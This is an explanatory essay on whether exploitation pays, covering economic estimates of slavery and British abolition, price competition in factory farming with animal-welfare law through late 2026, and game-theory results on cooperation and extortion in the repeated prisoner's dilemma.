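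Two studies from October 2025 estimate what the whole country lost through slavery. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) models the American economy in 1860, with free and enslaved workers in every county. Free workers choose where to live, what job to do and how hard to work, while owners make these choices for enslaved workers. Abolishing slavery in the model raises total output by 9.1%. Farming shrinks by 5.4%, but manufacturing grows by 26.5% as freed workers move into new jobs and to the North. Slaveholders lose all their profit, and the welfare of free workers falls by 0.7% because they face more competition for the better jobs. Owners would have had to pay enslaved workers nearly thirteen times as much to get them to agree to the lives they led.

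Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, find a large gain from emancipation even though they expect output to fall, because they count the harm to the slaves. An owner ignored that harm and kept slaves at work as long as their output covered his own expense of about $60 a year per person, half for food and other upkeep and half for the annual cost of the purchase price. The yearly gain from freeing one person is the dollar value of the harm to that person minus the owner's $60. There were four million people to free, in a country with a national income of $4.17 billion.

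| How the cost to the slave is estimated | Cost per person per year | Gain from freeing one person | Total gain as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wage that freed people were offered for gang work | $100 | $40 | 4% |
| That wage plus payment for the hours outside work | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| What people demand for accepting a risk of death | $420 | $360 | 35% |

The range is wide because nobody can observe the price at which a free person would accept slavery. The first row is meant as a low estimate, but it rests on the assumption that slaves normally worked in gangs, which the critics of Fogel and Engerman dispute. In the last row, Hornbeck and Logan value a life at 150 times yearly income, a typical ratio in studies of dangerous jobs, and convert it to a yearly cost at 7% interest. This equates slavery with death, which may overstate or understate the loss for a given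 person.

The studies differ on output mainly because Allen and colleagues assume freed workers can move to wherever they are most productive, while Hornbeck and Logan leave such moves out. Neither result simply describes what happened after 1865. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that racial violence and laws restricting Black workers kept many of them in the South, so their 9.1% is better read as the cost of slavery than as the gain the country received. Both studies find that slavery destroyed more value than it gave the owners.

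Slaves had the most to gain from an agreement to free them, but they generally couldn't pay for one. By Hornbeck and Logan's figures, a person who borrowed $430 at 7% would have owed $30 a year in interest, out of a free labour income of about $40. Hardly anyone would lend on those terms to someone with no property, and many owners refused to sell.

The Civil War tested slavery more severely than the market had. The Confederacy had about nine million people, over a third of them slaves, against some 22 million in the Union. Slavery helped the Confederacy keep fighting, since slaves grew food and dug fortifications while a large share of the white men served in the army. But slaves also escaped to the Union side, and about 180,000 Black soldiers fought for it. The Confederate government authorised Black troops only in March 1865, weeks before its main army surrendered.

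One war is not enough evidence that slavery makes states lose wars. Russian serfdom supported the armies of an expanding state for centuries, though Poland-Lithuania also had serfs and other powers eventually partitioned it. In Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, the slaves rose up, defeated Napoleon's attempt to restore slavery and founded Haiti in 1804. Forced labour can pay for soldiers, but it also gives the people forced to work reasons to help the enemy. Which effect matters more depends on whether an enemy offers them freedom.

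### Slave wealth and British industry

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that profits from the slave trade did much to finance Britain's industrial revolution. History Reclaimed's campaigning briefing *Britain Slavery and anti slavery* (2021) quotes David Brion Davis, a leading historian of slavery, who wrote that other scholars have "wholly discredited" this claim. Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth reopened the question in 2022 with a broader measure, the wealth that Britons held in slave plantations. Britain compensated slave owners when it abolished slavery, and the payment records show where in Britain they lived. By the 1830s, places with more slaveholding wealth had less farming and more cotton mills nearby, although they had looked much like other places before British slaveholding expanded in the 1640s.

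Because rich industrial towns might have produced more people who could afford plantations, Heblich and his colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of slave wealth. When storms or calms lengthened a slave voyage, more of the captives died, and traders who lost money were less likely to stay in the business. Places whose traders had met bad weather had less slave wealth generations later. Allen and colleagues note that the explanation depends on imperfect capital markets. If money had moved easily around the country, a planter's fortune would have been no more likely to finance a mill near his home than one elsewhere.

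The study makes it likely that slavery sped up British industrialisation, but it doesn't show that slavery was necessary for it. It also doesn't directly contradict Davis, since the profits of shipping slaves were much smaller than the wealth in the plantations. In either case, Britain had a large stake in slavery when it began to withdraw from it.

### What Britain gave up

British ships carried 52% of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and freed the slaves in most of the empire under an act of 1833. The navy also tried to stop other countries' slave ships, and Britain kept up the campaign until Cuba, the last large importer, closed its market in 1867. In their 1999 article *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape estimated that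 all this cost Britain 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years. They also counted about 5,000 British deaths, mostly from disease. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

| Source of the loss, 1808–67 | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Navy, courts and diplomacy | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
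| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade, including supplies sold to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Business lost by sugar shippers | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24% |
| Published total | 1.78% |

The items add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the entry for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with supplies sold to slave traders. Most of the estimate is business that British firms did not do, and the patrols, courts and diplomacy account for only about a thirty-fifth of the total. The historian Alan Lester describes British press reports that quoted Kaufmann and Pape's phrase "most expensive" moral action as if it referred to the navy's patrols alone.

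That is the right kind of loss to count when asking what a competitor gives up by refusing to exploit people, but the amount is doubtful. A Liverpool merchant who stopped shipping slaves could ship something else, and lost sales are larger than lost profits. According to History Reclaimed, David Eltis, a historian of the slave trade, found that Britain spent almost as much on suppressing the trade between 1816 and 1862 as it had earned in profits from it over the 47 years to 1807. If direct spending on suppression took only about 0.05% of national income, the earlier profits are unlikely to have been anywhere near 0.55%, even allowing for the smaller economy at the time. The true cost may therefore have been well below 1.78%, though still large for a policy that mainly benefited foreigners.

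Planters bore the sharpest losses. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while it rose by more than 210% in competing slave economies that could still import slaves. Britain's share of the world's sugar dropped to 15% by 1850.

### Why Britain persisted

Britain's naval campaign against the slave trade succeeded too slowly for its success to explain why it continued. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises a paper by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who traced the patrols through archival records. At the peak, around 1850, more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was hunting slave ships. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people. But slavers could change flags, and they carried about 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. The large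 drop came when Brazil, under British pressure, enforced a ban on slave imports in 1850.

Explanations of abolition based on self-interest face several objections. British sugar production reached a record in 1805, so most historians now reject Williams's view that abolition gave up little because sugar slavery was already in decline. Others suspected a scheme to control the seas or deprive foreign planters of labour, but Kaufmann and Pape point out that the African naval bases were far from valuable trade routes. They add that stopping the foreign slave trade made tropical goods more expensive for nearly everyone in Britain except West Indian planters, who had little political influence by then. The Victorian Web quotes the historian Howard Temperley's view that expanding the slave trade would have served Britain's interests best.

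Strategic motives may help explain why Britain banned the slave trade when it did, in 1807, but they don't explain why Parliament was still voting to keep the African squadron in 1850. Defenders of the trade had long argued that Britain's colonial system supported its sea power. Petley (2015) finds that the victory at Trafalgar in 1805 and the revolution in Haiti helped to weaken this argument. Robin Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, adds that Parliament expected the United States to end slave imports in 1808 and did not want it to get the moral credit. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, lists resistance by slaves in the colonies among the main explanations of British abolition. Such resistance probably contributed, because revolts made plantations riskier to own and compensation more attractive.

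Kaufmann and Pape give most of the credit to religion and close elections. The core of the antislavery movement was Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who stood outside the established Church. They saw slavery, aristocratic rule and the Church's privileges as parts of the same corruption. In 1807 the governing conservatives found it easier to concede a ban on the slave trade than parliamentary reform. After the vote was extended in 1832, Dissenters made up about a fifth of the electorate and often held the balance between the parties, so governments found it safer to continue the campaign than to drop it. Gwee and Tan's finding that ideology was the main influence on votes about the patrols fits this account, since a committed minority can decide policy when everyone else is evenly divided.

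Many supporters of abolition knew it would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. The £20 million that Parliament voted to compensate slaveholders in 1833 was about 5% of a year's national income, and Britain finished repaying the debt only in 2015. But it isn't clear how much of the support for abolition came from direct disvalue, meaning opposition to slavery for its own sake. Many Dissenters believed God would punish England for tolerating slavery, and some took the loss of the American colonies as a warning. They held a religious form of the tracking claim, that a wicked nation could not prosper for long, so they thought abolition was prudent as well as right.

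### Why Britain could afford it

Britain remained the leading naval and industrial power throughout the campaign. Even if Kaufmann and Pape's figure is correct, Britain could absorb the loss because its economy grew by roughly 2% a year in this period. A steady loss of 1.78% of income therefore put the country about a year behind where it would have been. Had abolition instead lowered the growth rate by 1.78 percentage points, after sixty years the economy would have been about a third of the size it could have reached. A power can survive giving up a profitable wrong that adds a fixed amount to its income. It is in much more danger if the profits compound, or if a rival can use such profits to win a decisive war in the meantime.

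Britain also had the advantage of giving up the slave trade after Trafalgar, when no rival could match its navy. The states that gained most in the sugar trade, Brazil and Spanish Cuba, were too weak to threaten it. Britain's campaign against the slave trade did strain relations with France and the United States, and a short conflict with Brazil preceded the Brazilian ban of 1850. A state in Moscow's position in the sixteenth century, fighting strong neighbours with too little tax revenue, would have found such a policy harder to adopt.

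Britain also kept some of the profits of slavery. In 1846 Parliament began to equalise the duties on sugar, which let slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil compete in the British market. The cotton mills, the country's most important export industry, bought most of their raw cotton from the American South until the Civil War.

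## Factory farming: price competition and animal suffering since the 1960s

In 1964 the British campaigner Ruth Harrison published *Animal Machines*, which described farms few of her readers had seen, with hens in wire cages, calves in crates too narrow to turn round in, and thousands of chickens in dimly lit sheds. Harrison observed that people call it cruelty when one person mistreats an animal but excuse the same treatment when an industry does it for money. The British government responded to the outcry by appointing a committee under the zoologist F. W. Rogers Brambell, which reported in December 1965. It recommended that every farm animal have room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs. In 1968 Parliament passed a law against causing livestock unnecessary pain, but its codes of practice were not binding, and cages remained legal.

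Defenders of the new methods argued that animals that grew and laid well must be contented. This argument applies the tracking claim to a single farm, and the Brambell committee did not accept productivity as proof of welfare. Crowding can make a cage more productive even though every hen in it does worse. Suppose five hens in a cage lay 300 eggs each a year, or 1,500 in all. With a sixth hen, each lays only 280, but the cage yields 1,680. If the extra 180 eggs are worth more than the sixth hen's feed and purchase price, the farmer gains by adding her.

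Price competition could bring this about even if no farmer wanted it. The first farmers to install cages sold their eggs at the old price and made extra profit. As others copied them, the price fell until farms without cages were losing money. The American economist Willard Cochrane had described this pattern in 1958 and called it a treadmill, because farmers have to keep adopting new methods just to stay in business. The careers site 80,000 Hours estimates in *Factory farming* that 97.5% of farmed animals now live in factory farms.

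### Faster-growing chickens

Competition changed the animals as well as the buildings. In 1945 American breeders began competing in the "Chicken of Tomorrow" contest, and crosses between the winning lines produced the first commercial broilers (chickens raised for meat). Broilers took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and take 5 or 6 today, according to the review *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*.

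Better feed could account for some of that change. Researchers at the University of Alberta raised three strains of chicken side by side on the same modern diet to isolate the effect of breeding. Breeders had stopped selecting one strain in 1957 and another in 1978, and the third was a commercial broiler from 2005.

| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Feed per kg of growth, to day 42 | Feed per kg of breast meat, days 22–56 |
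|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.88 kg | 28.2 kg |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 1.90 kg | 17.0 kg |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.67 kg | 9.4 kg |

The 1957 birds wasted some of their feed, which makes them look less efficient than they were. But an earlier experiment also found that breeding mattered far more than diet. In *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers*, Havenstein, Ferket and Qureshi (2003) tested a 1957 strain and a 2001 strain on feed from each era. At 42 days, the 1957 strain weighed 539 g on the 1957 feed and 578 g on the 2001 feed. The 2001 strain weighed 2,126 g on the 1957 feed and 2,672 g on the 2001 feed. To reach 1.8 kg, a 2001 bird on 2001 feed needed 32 days and about 2.7 kg of feed, while a 1957 bird on 1957 feed would have needed 101 days and about 8 kg.

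The Alberta study measured growth and meat, so it provides little evidence about pain. The researchers noticed that the modern birds stood with their legs further apart, and warned that skeletons, immune systems and the welfare of breeding birds would need attention. Few birds of either strain died in Havenstein and colleagues' experiment, but the modern strain's death rate was about twice as high. HSUS, an American animal protection group, estimates that about 1% of broilers die or have to be culled because of leg problems.

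Losing that 1% of birds costs a farm roughly 1% of its income, and fast growth saves far more. Feed makes up about two-thirds of the cost of producing a chicken, so halving the feed per kilogram cuts the total cost by about a third. A breeder who accepts the lameness to get the growth therefore easily outcompetes one who does not. Birds that are in pain but still walk to the feeder and gain weight do not count as a loss.

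Competition can reduce health problems that cost money. In a 2001 report cited by HSUS, the breeding company Aviagen projected that the rate of tibial dyschondroplasia, a growth defect that weakens the leg bone, would fall from about 8% in 1989 to under 2% by 2005. Estimates of how common the defect is vary widely, however. The evidence on hearts is also less one-sided than campaigners sometimes suggest. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a recent review, explains how larger muscles strain the circulation more but warns against concluding that rapid growth inevitably makes it fail.

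The parents of broiler chickens inherit the same appetite as their offspring, but they have to live long enough to breed, and they become too heavy to breed well if they eat as much as they want. Farms therefore ration their feed, which leaves the birds hungry for much of their lives, and better care cannot easily fix this.

Going back to slower-growing chickens would be expensive. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* models a higher-welfare broiler that takes 56 days to reach 2.2 kg, compared with 34 or 35 for a current bird. The slower bird uses 27% more feed energy. If feed is two-thirds of the total cost, this would raise that cost by about 18%, not counting the extra weeks in the shed. The same study estimates that breeding for the fastest growth biologically possible would save only another 1.2 days. Breeders have therefore achieved most of the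 possible gain in growth speed, but any producer who gave it up alone would still be at a large disadvantage.

### What it costs one farmer to give up cages

Estimates of the cost of cage-free eggs differ a good deal. *Effects of housing system on the costs of commercial egg production* (Matthews and Sumner, 2015) compared three systems on one American farm. Total costs were 36% higher in an aviary, a barn with several levels hens can move between, than in conventional cages, and 13% higher in enriched cages, which are larger and have perches and a nesting area. Moving from enriched cages to an aviary would add about 20%. About twice as many hens died in the aviary as in either kind of cage, so more freedom did not improve every part of the hens' lives. Loose hens can peck more of their flockmates, which is one reason Muir's work on breeding calmer hens matters outside the laboratory.

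A draft law from the European Commission, the EU's executive, implies a much lower figure. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that the leaked text puts the added production cost at 0.3 euro cents per egg, including 0.1 cents for ending the killing of male chicks. If the remaining 0.2 cents is an average over all EU eggs, and only the 34.5% of hens still in cages have to move, the cost is about 0.6 cents per affected egg. It is so low partly because the long transition lets farmers wait until their cages wear out.

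Take a farmer with 50,000 caged hens, each laying 300 eggs a year. An egg costs him 10 cents to produce and sells for 10.5 cents. Suppose that giving up cages adds 1 cent to the cost of each egg, which is between the two estimates.

| What happens | Average price per egg | Cost per egg | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| He keeps the cages | 10.5 cents | 10 cents | €75,000 |
| He gives them up alone, with no premium | 10.5 cents | 11 cents | −€75,000 |
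| He gives them up alone and sells 40% of his eggs for 2 cents extra | 11.3 cents | 11 cents | €45,000 |
| Every farm gives them up, with no imports | 11.5 cents | 11 cents | €75,000 |
| Every farm gives them up, but imported cage eggs sell for 10.8 cents | 10.8 cents | 11 cents | −€30,000 |

Without a premium, giving up cages costs the farmer €150,000 a year, or €3 per hen, and he will eventually have to sell. The most likely buyer is a neighbour who kept his cages and made a profit. The hens go back into cages, and the industry has lost a farmer who objected to caging them. With a partial premium he survives, but the neighbour still earns more and can expand faster.

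If every farm has to change at once, the farmer loses nothing. Shoppers pay 1 cent more per egg and buy slightly fewer. This works only if cage eggs cannot be imported. In the last row, foreign farms still use cages and set the price, so the whole domestic industry loses money.

### When Britain and the EU acted

From January 1999, Britain banned sow stalls, metal crates in which a pregnant sow cannot turn round. On farms that used them, a sow could spend nearly all of her sixteen-week pregnancy in one. Farms in the rest of the EU could keep using stalls until 2013, and British shops could still sell their pork. Between 1998 and 2008 the number of pigs in the UK fell from about 8 million to under 5 million, and by 2008 British farms supplied only about half of the pig meat eaten in the country.

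British pig farmers, who often blame the ban for the herd's decline, faced other problems at the same time. Pig prices collapsed across Europe in 1998, a strong pound made imports cheap, and outbreaks of swine fever and foot-and-mouth disease followed in 2000 and 2001. Nobody can say with much confidence how much of the decline the ban caused. Even if it caused all of it, about three-fifths of the herd remained, and its sows no longer lived in stalls. The ban probably moved some suffering abroad, but it didn't move all of it.

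A 1999 EU directive banned conventional battery cages for hens across the whole trading bloc from January 2012. The cages allowed each hen 550 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper. At the deadline, 13 member states had not fully complied, and the Commission began legal proceedings against them. Egg prices jumped that spring as production fell, but the industry did not collapse as British pig farming had. Tariffs kept most foreign eggs out, and fresh eggs are harder to transport than frozen pork.

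Farmers were still competing on price, so many replaced the banned cages with the cheapest legal alternative, the enriched cage. It gives each hen 750 square centimetres, a perch and a nest. According to FarmingUK, about 135 million EU hens were still living in such cages in 2025. Protection from imports also proved temporary. When the EU suspended tariffs on Ukrainian goods in 2022 to help Ukraine during the war, imports of Ukrainian eggs rose sharply. Many of these eggs came from cages that would have been illegal in the EU. The EU brought back limits on these imports in 2024.

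### Proposition 12

California's Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018, requires at least 24 square feet for each breeding sow and bans the sale of pork that does not meet this standard, wherever the pigs were raised. California buys almost all its pork from other states, so a rule covering only Californian farms would have helped very few sows. *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), by Animal Wellness Action and Center for Humane Economy, reports that 63% of California voters supported Proposition 12 and 78% of Massachusetts voters supported a similar measure.

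The National Pork Producers Council, which represents pig farmers, sued on the grounds that California was in effect regulating farms in other states. It estimated that compliance would raise farms' costs by about $13 per pig, or 9.2%. In May 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. The law treated California's farmers and outsiders alike, and the majority held that a state may decide what its shops sell even when this affects producers elsewhere. Hawkins, Arita and Meyer (2024) found in *Proposition 12 Pork Retail Price Impacts on California Consumers* that prices for the cuts covered by the law then rose by about 20% on average.

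Because the law applies to imports, farmers outside California cannot undercut compliant ones there. Animal Wellness Action and Center for a Humane Economy, which campaign for the law, say that over 45% of American pork already comes from farms without gestation crates, the American name for sow stalls, and that California and Massachusetts buy only 6% of the total. They cite these figures to reassure farmers that nobody has to convert. But if the figures are right, suppliers could probably meet much of the demand by sending existing crate-free pork to California and selling the rest elsewhere, without moving many sows out of crates. Some farms did have to rebuild, since group pens often provide less than the required 24 square feet per sow. The number of sows that are better off is therefore probably well below the number whose meat Californians eat.

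The law also gave some producers a reason to support it. Some large producers, including Clemens Food Group and Iowa Select Farms, oppose overturning it, according to the two campaign groups. A company that has paid for new barns would lose its protected market if pork from farms that use crates could enter California again.

### The position in late 2026

Proposition 12's opponents turned to Congress after losing in court. They argue that farmers would otherwise face different rules in each state (Martin, 2026, *Proposition 12 Fight Puts U.S. Hog Production Rules Back in the Spotlight*). The House farm bill included the "Save Our Bacon Act", a provision to override such state laws, but the Senate committee's June draft left it out (Bridges, 2026, *Senate Ag Committee Farm Bill Spares Animal Welfare Law, for Now*). On 6 December, the leaders of both agriculture committees released a compromise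 text that also omits the provision (SEJ, 2026, *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line*).

The pork council said in a statement that it would keep pressing for a federal solution, according to Southeast AgNET's *National Pork Producers Council Expresses Disappointment* (2026). Congress has not yet voted on the bill. Its supporters hope for a vote before the end of the year, though the debate is likely to be long, according to MPR News' *U.S. farm bill text released, calls for food-aid program renewal* (2026).

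In Europe, nearly 1.4 million people signed a petition to end the caging of farm animals, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it missed the deadline. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not giving a new timetable. Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026) explains that the ruling does not itself ban any cages. The Commission had already announced plans for new rules on hens and broilers by the end of 2026 and on pigs by July 2027.

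The Commission is due to present its poultry proposal on 9 December. Under the leaked draft, new or refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, but existing ones would have 12 years. If the law takes effect in 2028, some hens could remain in cages until 2040. Britain plans to end enriched cages in January 2032, which would again hold its farmers to stricter rules than their European competitors. The EU draft reportedly includes comparable welfare standards for imported poultry products. Without them, imports produced to lower standards could undercut EU egg farmers, as happened to British pig farmers after 1999.

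### Knowing that animals feel pain

Most people who buy these products believe that the animals can feel pain. Faunalytics' *Animals, Food, and Technology Survey 2020*, which surveyed 1,113 American adults, found that 91.7% believe animals feel pain in roughly the same way as humans. In a survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 87.3% said this of farmed animals, but 97.5% said that eating them was a personal choice. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy cites a 2018 survey in which 62–79% of people in the United States, Brazil, India and Russia agreed that food animals feel pain about as humans do. It also notes that laws against animal cruelty typically exempt farm animals.

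In ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, a podcast interview, Carlsmith says that most people who eat meat would refuse to kick a chicken and would readily accept that a pig writhing in a slaughterhouse is in pain. He doesn't think factory farming depends much on denying that animals suffer, and he points out that slavery did not depend on denying that slaves suffered. He thinks it matters more how much weight people give to the suffering. He also thinks chickens are easier to ignore because they are out of sight, and worries that people could neglect digital workers in the same way.

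Low concern is only one explanation. In the Faunalytics survey, 50.7% supported radical changes such as a ban on factory farming, far more than the share who avoid its products. Some respondents overstate their support, since answering a survey commits them to nothing. But a shopper who buys cage-free eggs pays all of the extra price and changes the lives of a few hens, while a voter who supports a ban can change the lives of millions and knows that everyone else will pay too. Someone who cares moderately about hens could therefore sensibly buy the cheaper eggs and still vote to ban them.

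## Do exploiters win? Repeated games, human subjects and AI agents

A caged hen cannot retaliate against the farmer, but many other victims of exploitation can. Exploiting them benefits the exploiter only if the gains exceed the losses from retaliation. Game theorists have studied this problem mainly through the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none.

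Defecting adds 2 points when the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) and 1 point when the other defects (1 instead of 0). Two players who care only about their own points will therefore both defect in a single game and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. If they expect to meet again, each can base later moves on earlier ones, so defecting now may lead the other player to defect later.

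The payoffs don't include any aversion to exploiting others, so the game shows what exploitation earns for someone who doesn't mind it. They also leave out the effects on anyone who isn't playing. Two serf owners who agree not to poach each other's peasants are cooperating in the game's sense, but their agreement makes the peasants worse off. A win for cooperators therefore supports the tracking claim only when everyone affected is a player.

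### Axelrod's tournaments

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) describes two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated game. Game theorists submitted 14 programs to the first. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each.

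The shortest entry, Tit for Tat, won with an average score of 504. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Eight entries were "nice", meaning they never defected first, except in some cases in the last couple of rounds. They took the top eight places, averaging between 472 and 504, and the best of the others averaged 401.

One of those others, Joss, played Tit for Tat except that it defected 10% of the time after an opponent cooperated. When Joss played Tit for Tat, its first unprovoked defection started a series of alternating retaliations. After its second unprovoked defection, in round 25, both programs defected for the rest of the game. Joss won by 241 points to 236, though each program could have scored 600.

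Tit for Tat can never outscore an opponent, because it defects only after the opponent has. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, point out that it came last in the first tournament if one counts pairings won instead of points. By the scores they reprint, Joss outscored 12 of its 14 opponents, more than any other entry did, but finished twelfth on points. (Their text says a different program outscored the most opponents, but the scores don't support that.) So whether exploiters win depends partly on what they are competing for. Total points are the right measure for traders or breeding animals, who keep what they gain from each encounter, but two claimants to one throne only need to beat each other.

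Rapoport and colleagues also replayed the tournament in two stages, with three groups of five programs and a final between the group winners. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, Tit for Tat won only 11% of the time. But the eight nice programs together won 99.7% of the time, so the advantage of never defecting first was much more robust than that of Tit for Tat.

Tit for Tat also won the second tournament, which had 62 entries from people who had read an analysis of the first. The players did not know how long each game would last. Some entrants had concluded that they should be more forgiving, and others that they should exploit forgiving programs. A program that defects only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th in the second. Tester, one of the programs that exploited it, defected every other round against opponents that let it and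 came 46th.

Harrington was the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice. Axelrod then simulated later generations in which each program's share of the population grew with its score. Harrington spread for about 200 generations, while there were still weak programs to exploit. As those programs disappeared, its scores fell, and it was extinct by the thousandth generation.

Later work has made Tit for Tat look less special. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs, and they found the original mix of opponents had suited it especially well. They also ran a much larger tournament with every program they could get. Knight's blog post *A new preprint* (2025) reports that the best of Axelrod's entries came only 16th in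 it, behind programs mostly trained by machine learning. Knight recommends being nice in long games where moves don't go wrong by accident, but also being "a little envious". The best modern programs still reciprocate, but they aren't pure cooperators.

### How long a relationship must last

Suppose each round is worth a fraction *w* of the one before, because the relationship may end or people prefer rewards sooner. A player facing Tit for Tat can cooperate throughout, defect throughout, or alternate between the two, starting with a defection.

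| Play against Tit for Tat | Total value | If *w* = 0.9 | If *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 / (1 − *w*) | 30 | 4.3 |
| Always defect | 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*) | 14 | 5.4 |
| Alternate | 5 / (1 − *w*²) | 26.3 | 5.5 |

(Axelrod's book gives 6.2 for the last entry, which seems to be a slip.) Constant defection stops beating steady cooperation once *w* reaches 1/2, and alternation stops at 2/3. Axelrod showed that if neither beats steady cooperation, nothing else does. A completely selfish player should therefore cooperate with Tit for Tat if the next round is worth at least two-thirds as much as this one.

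A small group of reciprocators can also succeed among defectors. When *w* is 0.9, two Tit for Tat players score 30 points each against one another, and two constant defectors score 10 each. A Tit for Tat player scores 9 against a constant defector. The group therefore outscores the surrounding defectors if at least about 5% of its members' interactions are with each other.

Axelrod used the same reasoning to explain why British and German soldiers in the First World War often avoided killing each other. In the trenches, small units faced the same enemy unit for long periods, so each could expect its restraint to be returned. In a mobile war they would have fought different units each time. A side also has little reason to cooperate if it can win outright with its first move. The Moriori could not respond to the invasion of 1835 by withholding cooperation later, because the invaders killed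 or enslaved them.

### How one player can enforce an unfair split

For three decades after Axelrod's first tournament, most game theorists assumed that no simple strategy could guarantee one player an unfair share. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found that many can, and called these strategies extortionate. Their proof uses determinants, but Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give an easier one in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*.

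Suppose Xenia wants her score to exceed the 1 point from mutual defection by three times as much as Yuri's does. To do this, she needs to remember only the last round.

1. After each possible outcome, Xenia cooperates with a fixed probability. If she has just cooperated and will do so again with probability 11/13, her cooperation has changed by −2/13. If she has just defected and will cooperate with probability 7/26, it has changed by +7/26.
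2. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, since a probability cannot keep rising above 1 or falling below 0.
3. Xenia chooses her probabilities so that the change after every outcome equals 1/26 of her gain minus three times Yuri's gain.
4. That difference must therefore average zero too. If *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ are their average scores per round, then *s*ₓ − 1 = 3(*s*ᵧ − 1), whatever Yuri does.

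| Last round | Xenia's gain over 1 | Yuri's gain over 1 | Hers minus three times his | Divided by 26 | Chance that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| Only Xenia cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only Yuri cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Yuri cooperates in every round, Xenia cooperates in 7/11 of them. She averages 3.73 points and he averages 1.91. If he defects in every round, she soon stops cooperating permanently, and each gets 1 point per round. Yuri can therefore raise his own score only by raising hers three times as much, and he does best by always cooperating, even though Xenia exploits him.

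As Xenia raises the extortion factor from 3 towards infinity, her best score rises only to 4.33, while Yuri's falls to 1, where he has no reason left to cooperate. Strategies with a factor of 1 include Tit for Tat, which enforces equal scores.

Press and Dyson simulated players like Yuri who make small changes to their behaviour and keep whatever raises their own score. All of them ended up cooperating fully with an extortioner. A player who realises what Xenia is doing might refuse to cooperate, lowering both their scores, in the hope that she will settle for less. But refusal fails if she has fixed her strategy and is no longer watching. Her power depends on Yuri's interest in his own points, so it differs from the power to coerce someone by threatening to hurt others they care about.

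### Why extortion fails in large populations

When two players with Xenia's strategy meet, each one's gain must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so they get 1 point each. An extortioner also gets 1 against Tit for Tat, because their gains must be equal while one is three times the other. In a population of 90 extortioners and 10 Tit for Tat players, every extortioner averages 1, and each Tit for Tat player averages (9 × 3 + 90 × 1) / 99, or about 1.18. Tit for Tat therefore spreads, even though no extortioner has lost a pairing.

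Extortion does better among people who cooperate no matter what. It spreads among them until extortioners make up four-ninths of the population, when the points they lose by playing each other cancel their gains from the cooperators. Both types then average about 2.5 points. Defectors could still invade this mixture, because someone who defected in every round would average 3.2.

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, likewise found that extortionate strategies evolve into less coercive ones. In the simulations by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, extortion helped break up populations of constant defectors, but more cooperative strategies then replaced it. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified a generous counterpart to extortion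 that did much better. A generous player takes the larger share of any shortfall from 3 points. If the partner averages 2.8, for example, a generous player with a factor of 3 averages 2.4. Generous players never outscore their partners, but two of them score 3 points each when they meet. In all but the smallest populations, they could replace any uncooperative strategy of the same mathematical type.

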